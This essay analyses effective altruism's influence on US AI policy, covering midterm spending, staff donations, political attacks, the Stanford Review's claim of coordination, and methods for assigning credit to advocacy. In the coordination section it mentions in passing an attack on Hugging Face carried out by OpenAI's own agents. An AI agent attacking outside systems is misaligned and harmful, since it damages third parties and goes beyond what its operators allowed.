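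*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups on both sides, much of which remained unspent. The table also uses federal filings up to 6 November, which *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) summarises by political camp. The groups' final reports were not due until December.

| Measure | Industry side | Regulation side |
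|---|---|---|
| Raised, as reported before the election | $125 million (Leading the Future) | $80 million (Public First Action) |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million (Leading the Future) | More than $63 million (Public First, by its own count) |
| Federal campaign spending filed by 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million, including populist groups |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (Leading the Future) | 10 of 17 (Public First) |

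The sums in the filings are smaller partly because they exclude overheads and state races. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. By any of these counts, the side that wanted more regulation spent more. Both sides spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $166 million.

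Leading the Future's success rate of 85% is weak evidence of its power, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Committees linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into one such race, Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, and she lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

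Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Donalds publicly supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose.

Two other committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. These results suggest that voters will punish some of the industry's allies. But Gage classes both committees as populist, separate from the AI safety camp, so their success was not the movement's.

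### Gifts from AI companies' staff

A campaign can spend direct gifts on staff, rallies or its own advertisements, while super PACs can't coordinate with candidates. The law limits each person to $3,500 per candidate in each election. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees had made 302 gifts worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI's employees had given more than $300,000. The campaigns went on for another seven months, so the final totals were presumably higher.

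Anthropic's staff gave the most to Bores ($186,000) and Wiener (more than $110,000). Bores also received $73,800 from Google employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees. OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the advertisements against him.

Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, suggested that effective altruism's influence may partly explain these gifts. Employees of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Redwood Research gave to the same two candidates. Anthropic responded that its staff donate as private citizens. Both explanations can be true, since people who joined an AI company because they worried about AI would probably support such candidates without being told to.

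### Why one race cannot isolate the effect of AI policy

The Manhattan race was a weak test of voters' views on AI, even though the two networks fought over it. Bores and Lasher both supported the RAISE Act, so a voter who cared only about that law had no strong reason to prefer either. Leading the Future's side also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration-enforcement contracts. Voters persuaded by those advertisements were objecting to his former employer rather than to AI regulation.

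It is not even clear whether the money helped or hurt Bores. Calvin, whose organisation supported Bores's law, says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash made him a contender. But $19 million of favourable advertising would also make a candidate better known.

The November results are hard to attribute to AI because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Hashim concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that more voters named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Their caution is worth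 taking seriously because they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would gain from claiming that AI decided the elections.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters word their questions. Earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th of the 39 issues that Blue Rose Research had voters assess. People who rarely think about AI may still call it important when a pollster mentions it. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills and water. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and none of those measures was about catastrophic risk.

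An election result alone cannot measure the effect of a campaign's message. A better test would compare many similar districts or vary the message within one. For example, a campaign could send a leaflet about AI safety to a random half of its undecided voters and one about housing to the other half, then poll both groups. The difference between their responses would measure the effect of the message.

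### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The most prominent attack of 2025 came in November, when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the charge to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that study AI risk or campaign against it. Weiss-Blatt estimates that a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, have given these groups more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy is by far the largest donor.

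A small circle of donors does pay for a large part of the field. Sacks also claimed that their money had changed public opinion. He cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. These match figures from the polling company Ipsos, which also put Canada and the Netherlands close to the American level. The American figure had risen by four points since 2022, while these donors were spending heavily, which suggests that their spending did little to make Americans more pessimistic about AI.

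Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. This is a good objection to Sacks, because a propaganda campaign about extinction should have made people fear it.

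The fight also included online ridicule. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked several accounts that mocked AI safety advocates to Leading the Future's network. One, called "Doomers are dumb", switched its focus to AI around October 2025, when a non-profit in the network began campaigning. Johnston was not a neutral investigator, because he runs the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

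### The campaign of September 2026

Trump officials criticised effective altruism in the week after Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) also quotes Trump telling Nvidia's chief executive that fear of an AI takeover was "a hoax". Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) adds that the New York Post linked some advocates of a slowdown, including Amodei, to the movement.

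The following week a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Axios obtained it, and *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was an unnamed Trump political adviser who did not work for the White House. Nothing published shows that the White House commissioned or adopted the memo.

The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among those who built the movement's network. It also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but did not tie any of these directly to Amodei.

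Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, but calling her brother Dario a founder of effective altruism greatly exaggerates the family's connection to it, and he denies being a member. Daniela said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials don't settle the matter, because the company had been trying to distance itself from an unpopular label.

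The officials had reasons to attack the movement that had little to do with its size. Forlini reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and damaging a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Effective altruism was also easy to attack because 70% of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey and its best-known donor was in prison for fraud. The attacks do not appear to have calmed the public. A Politico poll that month found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

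### The Stanford Review's claim of coordination

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, said it had investigated evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated AI slowdown. The newspaper said they used the attack on Hugging Face, an open letter from AI companies' staff, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon.

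People in such a story may be connected because they have the same donor, believe the same things, or agreed in advance on who would do what. Only an advance agreement is coordination, and proving one would take messages, shared drafts or a timetable that is hard to explain otherwise.

| Event in 2026 | Link that the newspaper cites | What the link supports |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July: Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduce AI bills | Anthropic ranks first or second among their donors | A common donor |
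| 28 July: 1,300 staff of AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Encode and another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise it | Joint planning of the letter |
| 26 August: METR and Redwood Research report on the attack | Authors' past jobs and the groups' donors | Shared funding and probably shared belief |
| Early September: Coxon resigns | Timing of an interview and of the first reposts | Probably joint planning of the announcement |
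| 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay | Rival chief executives endorse it within hours | Agreement, and perhaps advance notice |

The evidence is weakest for the link to Congress. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates, so money listed under Anthropic's name comes from its employees or its political committee. Obernolte had released a draft covering much of the same material a month before the attack, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against his co-author, which would be unlikely if they were working together.

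The staff letter was a joint effort, and its organisers acknowledged help from the two non-profits. The newspaper tries to connect the non-profits to effective altruism through their leaders' careers. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has a solid tie to the movement, having spoken at EA Global in 2016 and later been a director at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist grantmaker. The newspaper adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund closed in 2022 and Hedley became a director in 2024.

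The newspaper cites a donation by his colleague Steven Adler to a Public First committee and Adler's work at the Roots of Progress Institute. It calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, an effective altruist, but he is much better known as an advocate of faster technological progress. Adler also used to work on safety at OpenAI, which is a more likely source of his views about AI companies.

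The newspaper is wrong about who founded or leads some of the organizations. It says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn was one of the institute's five founders, and two of the others, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have led it. He supplies most of the fund's money, but that does not mean he runs it. Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research but founded it with others. The newspaper is right that Beth Barnes founded and leads METR.

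METR and Redwood have close ties to the movement, and readers of their report should know that. But they worked with OpenAI's permission and on its terms, so a plot involving the report would have needed the cooperation of OpenAI, whose president was funding the other side. The newspaper also mentions whom one researcher used to date, but that is not evidence of a plot.

Its best evidence concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account less than a week old with no followers. Within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted the announcement, including those of Calvin and of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher. They could have found the post through the interview, but more likely someone had told them to expect it. So Coxon probably planned his announcement with a newspaper and a few allies,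 as people who resign in protest often do.

That does not connect Coxon to the other events. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", which makes him an unlikely partner for Amodei. No one could have planned the whole sequence, since it began with an attack by OpenAI's own agents. The evidence fits a simpler account in which people who had worried about AI for years, and often had the same donors, saw an opportunity and took it, with some of them helping one another.

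The article contains no reply from any of the people it accuses.

### Whether hostility shows influence

An attack is better evidence of influence when the attacker gives something up to make it. Officials give up almost nothing by posting on X, and Sacks could blame the movement for public opinion he disliked. Leading the Future's donors spent tens of millions of dollars, which suggests they expected laws like the RAISE Act to spread. Kovacevich thinks they founded the network in response to Anthropic's support for such laws. That is evidence of Anthropic's influence, but it is evidence of the movement's influence only to the extent that Anthropic and the movement overlap.

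The attacks on Bores also caused problems for the donors. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

The movement and its allies lost some access to the executive branch. Collin Burns probably lost his post at CAISI in April because he had worked at Anthropic. When some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it, and one told Axios that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The September campaign didn't cause either event, since both happened months earlier. Both also involved Anthropic, whose quarrel with the Pentagon is enough to explain them.

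The September attacks had less visible effect on policy. On 29 September, five days after Axios reported on the memo, Trump signed an accord with six companies, including Anthropic. None of the four people he chose to lead his Super Intelligence Force has a known EA tie, but a Republican president would probably have picked similar people without the attacks. The attacks may also have discouraged officials from offering jobs to people with EA ties, or discouraged those people from applying, but neither would leave a record.

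Outside the executive branch, the political consequences were minor. The Stanford Review counted 27 members of Congress who had reposted Coxon's announcement. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill. He instead spent months criticising the AI industry's super PACs, and won his race for the state Senate.

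## How much would have happened anyway: methods for assigning credit

Opponents of effective altruism and some of its members agree that the movement has changed AI policy a great deal. Checking this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the movement, which nobody can observe. As partial substitutes, evaluators can use process tracing, which tests whether a particular chain of events took place, and counterfactual estimates, which put explicit numbers on how things would otherwise have gone. Both methods make a claim easier to dispute, but neither can make it certain.

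### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (November 2013), Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, asked whether philanthropy had a record of changing policy at a reasonable cost. He asked several political scientists whether anyone had compared a large number of campaigns, and apparently nobody had. The most famous successes also seemed the hardest to assess.

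One of Karnofsky's examples was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity that began a campaign against smoking in 1991 and spent about $700 million on it. The foundation's evaluation estimated that the work had reduced the number of smokers by 5.3 to 14.2 million, or $49 to $132 per smoker, figures he had not vetted. The foundation had funded research, young researchers and a campaign group, and had indirectly supported lobbying in many states, but policy changed little until after 1996. By then, taxes, lawsuits and changing habits could explain some of the fall in smoking.

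Karnofsky made policy grants anyway, partly because, on a rough comparison, money seemed to go further there. Total US lobbying spending was about $3 billion a year, and a donor who spent $1 billion a year on policy would outspend the country's top 18 think tanks combined. These figures suggest that a donor can become prominent in a policy debate fairly cheaply, but not that prominence changes the outcome.

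The political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explained why credit is hard to assign in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They compared two well-funded American campaigns that used similar methods. Health care reform became law in 2010, while a bill to cap carbon emissions never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference might have been mainly luck. Teles later told Firetail, for *A shield not a sword*, that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success", because a terrible strategy can still coincide with a win.

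Credit is hard to assign in AI policy for further reasons. There are very few cases, and many groups worked on each one. The cases are also not independent, since New York amended its law to match California's. Much of the best evidence is private, including the drafts that RAND staff sent to the White House. The people who know most have reasons to claim success, because grantees want more funding and funders want to have chosen well. Schmitt told Firetail that "so much evaluation is just self-justification".

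Independent historical research can correct some overstated claims of credit. GiveWell published a historian's study of a health programme for homeless people that others had repeatedly described as one of philanthropy's clearest successes. The historian still gave philanthropy significant credit, but less than a short entry in a list of 100 success stories had suggested.

Teles and Schmitt recommended judging a donor's whole set of grants over many years, and judging organisations by how well they adapt. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* proposes a more structured approach, rating a campaign on nine conditions such as good timing and effective champions. These methods help a funder decide whom to support. Open Philanthropy used Teles and Schmitt's kind of reasoning when it funded RAND because of Matheny's record. Both methods are less useful to an outsider who wants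 to know whether the money had an effect, particularly in a small field where the best-informed judges often share donors with the people they judge.

### Process tracing, with SB 53 as the example

In process tracing, a researcher lists rival explanations of an event, works out what evidence each should have left, and then looks for it. IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* describes a Ugandan case in which evaluators asked whether a network had influenced a decision to give local communities more of the fee that tourists pay to see gorillas. The evaluators distrusted their own impression that the network had succeeded, because they had expected it to.

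Two kinds of test are especially useful for assessing an explanation. Failing a "hoop test" seriously weakens the explanation, but passing adds little support. For a claim that campaigners caused a law, the hoop test is whether they were at work before the text appeared. "Smoking gun" evidence, such as an email in which a senator's aide pastes in the campaigners' wording, would strongly support the claim, though its absence proves little.

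SB 53 offers a practical example. The table sets the campaigners' claim against two rivals.

| Explanation | Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Without the sponsors' campaign, California would have had no frontier AI law by the end of 2025 | Sponsors active before the main clauses appear; their wording in early drafts; industry opposition |
| Public alarm | Legislators would have passed a similar law anyway, because ChatGPT had worried voters | Similar bills from legislators with no link to the sponsors; pressure for strict rules |
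| Mild rules | Large developers wanted a light law and would have got one anyway | Early company support; cuts that match companies' requests; little opposition at the end |

The next step is to decide how probable each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. The probabilities below are invented, including the one-in-three chance that each explanation starts with.

| Evidence | If campaign | If public alarm | If mild rules | Chance of "campaign" afterwards |
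|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three groups sponsored the bill before Wiener added the safety rules | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 53% |
| He added them after the governor's experts reported | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 53% |
| He then cut the bill to meet opponents' concerns | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 53% |
| Trade associations still opposed it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 62% |

For the first row, multiplying each starting chance of one third by its probability gives 0.30, 0.17 and 0.10. These add up to 0.57, and 0.30 is 53% of that. Each later row starts from the previous row's result.

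The first row comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee, which listed the same three sponsors for the original, narrower bill and had received no timely opposition to it. If companies had been behind the bill, a company or trade association would probably have been among the early backers, so this evidence is least likely under "mild rules".

The second piece of evidence doesn't help decide between the three explanations, because a governor might ask experts for advice under any of them. Encode AI (2025) said in July that the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations, which is true but doesn't show who made the law possible.

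The cuts support the "mild rules" explanation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists some lesser-known cuts alongside the well-known ones. Wiener barred cities and counties from adding their own rules, and he removed a provision letting the attorney general update which developers the law covers. The remaining opposition is evidence against the explanation, though the industry was divided. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while Chris Lehane of OpenAI argued for nationwide rules instead.

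The final 62% is the probability that the campaign was necessary, given these inputs. It is not the campaign's share of the credit, and it applies to the whole campaign, including sponsors with no known tie to effective altruism.

The result also depends heavily on its assumptions. Wiener had worked with two of the three groups on SB 1047, so they might have sponsored his next bill whatever the reason for it. If their early sponsorship is equally likely under all three explanations, the answer falls from 62% to 41%. A sceptic who keeps the table's probabilities but initially gives the campaign a 10% chance ends at 26%, so the evidence is too weak to bring people with different starting points into agreement.

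The arithmetic also assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true, although Wiener's own convictions could be a fourth. It treats each piece of evidence as independent, but the cuts and the remaining opposition are plainly related.

Experts disagree about whether to assign numerical probabilities to the evidence. According to *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), the main dispute is over how to set the probability of a qualitative observation. *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* recommends a "middle path" of evidence tests and written scoring guides without formal updating. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, warns that evaluators are prone to confirmation bias. Using numbers doesn't remove that bias, but it does show where two people disagree. Here the main disagreement is about the early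 sponsorship, and Wiener's correspondence with the three groups could largely settle it.

### Putting numbers on the alternative

Process tracing can show how and why a cause produced an effect, but it cannot estimate the net effect, according to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*. Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016), in *Clearing the fog*, think evaluators should accept this, because so many factors shape a policy change that the usual comparison with and without a programme does not work. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, likewise aim to raise confidence that a programme had an effect, not to measure it. That is enough for a historian, but a donor choosing between two campaigns needs at least a rough idea of the size of each one's effect.

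A simple estimate needs four inputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at the start of 2025 California had a 60% chance of passing a frontier AI law that year with the campaign and a 35% chance without it. If the law failed, a similar one would arrive three years later. The chance that the state would actually enforce the law is 40%. The campaign's expected gain, counted in years of enforced law, is then:

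(0.60 − 0.35) × 3 × 0.40 = 0.30 years

That is between three and four months. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.30 years |
| Chance of a law without the campaign | 35% | 55% | 0.06 years |
| Years brought forward | 3 | 10 | 1.00 year |
| Chance of enforcement | 40% | 10% | 0.08 years |
| Chance of a law with the campaign | 60% | 100% | 0.78 years |

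Either 35% or 55% is defensible for the first of these inputs, and the gain is five times as large at 35%. Enforcement matters nearly as much, and by December 2026 California had announced no case under SB 53. The last row shows the effect of hindsight, where an evaluator puts the chance at 100% because the law did pass and so more than doubles the campaign's estimated value. A funder who does this for every success and ignores failures such as SB 1047 will overrate the whole programme.

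The estimate also counts only years of enforced law. Estimating the reduction in risk would require knowing how much danger a year of SB 53 removes, and nobody has measured that.

### Why the credits do not add up

While SB 53 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presented the bill as the work of the governor's own experts. A few weeks later, on signing day, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) credited a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the three sponsors. Each account suited the time it was published, and both could be right. If the law needed the senator, the sponsors and the experts, removing any one of them would have stopped it, so each could claim full credit and the shares would add up to 300%.

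Suppose two groups, A and B, campaign for a law that has a 10% chance of passing without either of them and a 60% chance with both. Together they add 50 percentage points. How much each adds depends on whether each needs the other's help to have an effect or could have achieved the same result alone.

| | Chance with only one group | Each group's own effect | Sum of the two claims |
|---|---|---|---|
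| The groups need each other | 20% | 40 points | 80 points |
| The groups do the same job | 55% | 5 points | 10 points |

In the first row, the claims add up to more than the 50 points available. In the second row, most of the credit goes unassigned, because either group would have done nearly as well without the other. Jade Leung's appointment in Britain may resemble the second row, since the same donor-funded field could probably have supplied someone else.

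Economists use the Shapley value to divide the total fairly. It averages what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have joined. In the first row, A adds 10 points if it arrives first and 40 if it arrives second, so its share is 25. In the second row, it adds 45 or 5, which also averages 25. The shares now add up to 50 in both rows. But a donor should not use these shares to decide whether to fund B once A is already at work, because B would add 40 points in the first row and only 5 in the second.

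### How the movement assesses itself

The best-known list of the movement's achievements comes from *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023) by Scott Alexander, a blogger who sympathises with the movement. He was answering critics after OpenAI's board, which included people with EA ties, dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Alexander credited EA with an achievement if the movement had either funded it or done the work. In AI policy, he included Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and, with the caveat "probably, I have no secret knowledge", Biden's executive order.

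His rule gives the movement full credit for any result it was involved in, even one that would have happened anyway. He was more careful about farm animals. His sources suggested that campaigns had freed about 800 million chickens from cages, but he claimed only 400 million because some of the groups were outside the movement. He made no similar deduction for the taskforce or the order. He also listed Politico's accusation that effective altruists had taken over Washington, which is a journalist's claim about the movement's power and not a separate result.

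Readers on the EA Forum disagreed about how much of the list recorded effective altruists gaining positions of power. One argued that much of it did, but another checked each item and counted only 3 of 26. The first reader then counted the AI items again and got 8 of 11, including the taskforce and the executive order. He thought that governments had so far founded institutes and promised money, and that the taskforce mainly put people worried about safety in charge of something.

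Judged by the six stages, the sceptic had the stronger case in late 2023, when the taskforce was a new office with few results. Since then, Trump has revoked Biden's order, but the taskforce has become an institute, and the companies say its tests led to fixes in their products. A new office can therefore turn out to be an achievement, but it is too early to tell when the office is announced.

MacAskill has since made a more modest claim, in a talk at the movement's San Francisco conference in early 2026. He gave figures for its work on global health and farm animals, including more than 300,000 lives saved since 2015, but none for AI or pandemics, where he said crisp figures were harder to give. He argued instead that biosecurity, AI safety and AI governance were now thriving fields that would be "far smaller and more impoverished" without the movement's early concern. He added that such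 claims need caveats about what would have happened anyway, and that the movement had made mistakes.

The claim about fields is easier to believe than a claim about any one law, because the grants and the people are on record. But MacAskill also defined effective altruists by how they think and act, whether or not they use the name, which lets the movement take credit for people who would deny belonging to it.

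Funders have published little that would test whether their own policy grants made a difference. Founders Pledge's review of Horizon, for example, had no comparison group, although adding one would cost little compared with the fellowships.

### The case that the net effect was negative

All these estimates assume that the movement pushed in a useful direction. Some critics, including people inside it, doubt that. Their main argument is that the people most afraid of advanced AI helped to create two of the companies racing to build it. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat, and Paul Christiano's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback helped to make ChatGPT usable. Several of Anthropic's founders were effective altruists, and its first investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. The movement's warnings about AI's power may also have attracted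 investors and generals, and the chip controls may have pushed China to compete harder.

Alexander listed some of these facts as achievements. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, replied that people in AI safety disagree about whether the training method and Anthropic did good or harm. He also noted that 200,000 lives, Alexander's figure for global health, is about 0.0025% of everyone alive. For anyone who takes extinction seriously, a tiny change in that risk, up or down, could therefore outweigh everything else on the list. Lifland thought the movement's effect was more likely positive than not, but not clearly so.

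Another invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the movement's help brought dangerous AI forward by three months, and each extra year of preparation would have cut the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. The help would then have raised the risk by 0.05 points. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 4 million lives, more than ten times the number MacAskill credits to health charities. If the movement's policy and research work cut the risk by 0.1 points, the movement would still have lowered it by 0.05 points overall. Nobody has measured either the increase or the reduction.

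The best reply is that the companies did not need effective altruists' help and would probably have raced anyway, perhaps a little later. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, over 30 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and Google had already invented the type of model behind ChatGPT. Defenders add that a company like Anthropic advocates for safety from inside the industry, and Anthropic did support SB 53.

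A defender who excuses the grant to OpenAI because others would have paid must apply the same test to the movement's successes, many of which others also wanted. Critics apply a double standard if they blame the movement for the whole AI race but give it no credit for the safety laws.

The other charge is that the movement's campaigns made AI safety a partisan issue and provoked a well-funded opposition. Teles and Schmitt warned that an early victory can mobilise opponents and make later change harder. In the estimate for SB 53, the campaign would have done harm if the chance of a law had been 65% without it and 60% with it. The evidence up to December 2026 is mostly against the charge. Federal attempts to cancel state laws failed in Congress, and New York and Illinois followed California. The industry also fought Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems, a subject far from the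 movement's concerns. Much of the opposition would therefore exist without effective altruism.

The policy work therefore looks more likely to have helped a little than to have done harm. Support for AI companies is much harder to judge, because its possible benefit and possible harm are both larger.

### A checklist for announced wins

These questions apply to any announcement that a group has changed policy on AI or biosecurity.

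1. Has the policy been adopted, does it bind anyone, and has anybody changed what they do because of it?
2. Does the person claiming the credit gain from it, and has anyone without a stake confirmed the claim?
3. If the claim is about effective altruism, is the tie one of identity, employment or funding, or only a shared opinion?
4. Did the group ask for this policy in writing before officials proposed it?
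5. Who else asked for the same thing, and would they have been enough?
6. Which of the group's original requests are missing from the final text?
7. What was the chance of the policy without the group, and how many years later might it have come?
8. Does the answer change if that chance rises by 20 points?
9. How many failed campaigns has the same group or funder left off its list?
10. Could the campaign have made anything worse, for instance by helping a company or uniting its opponents?
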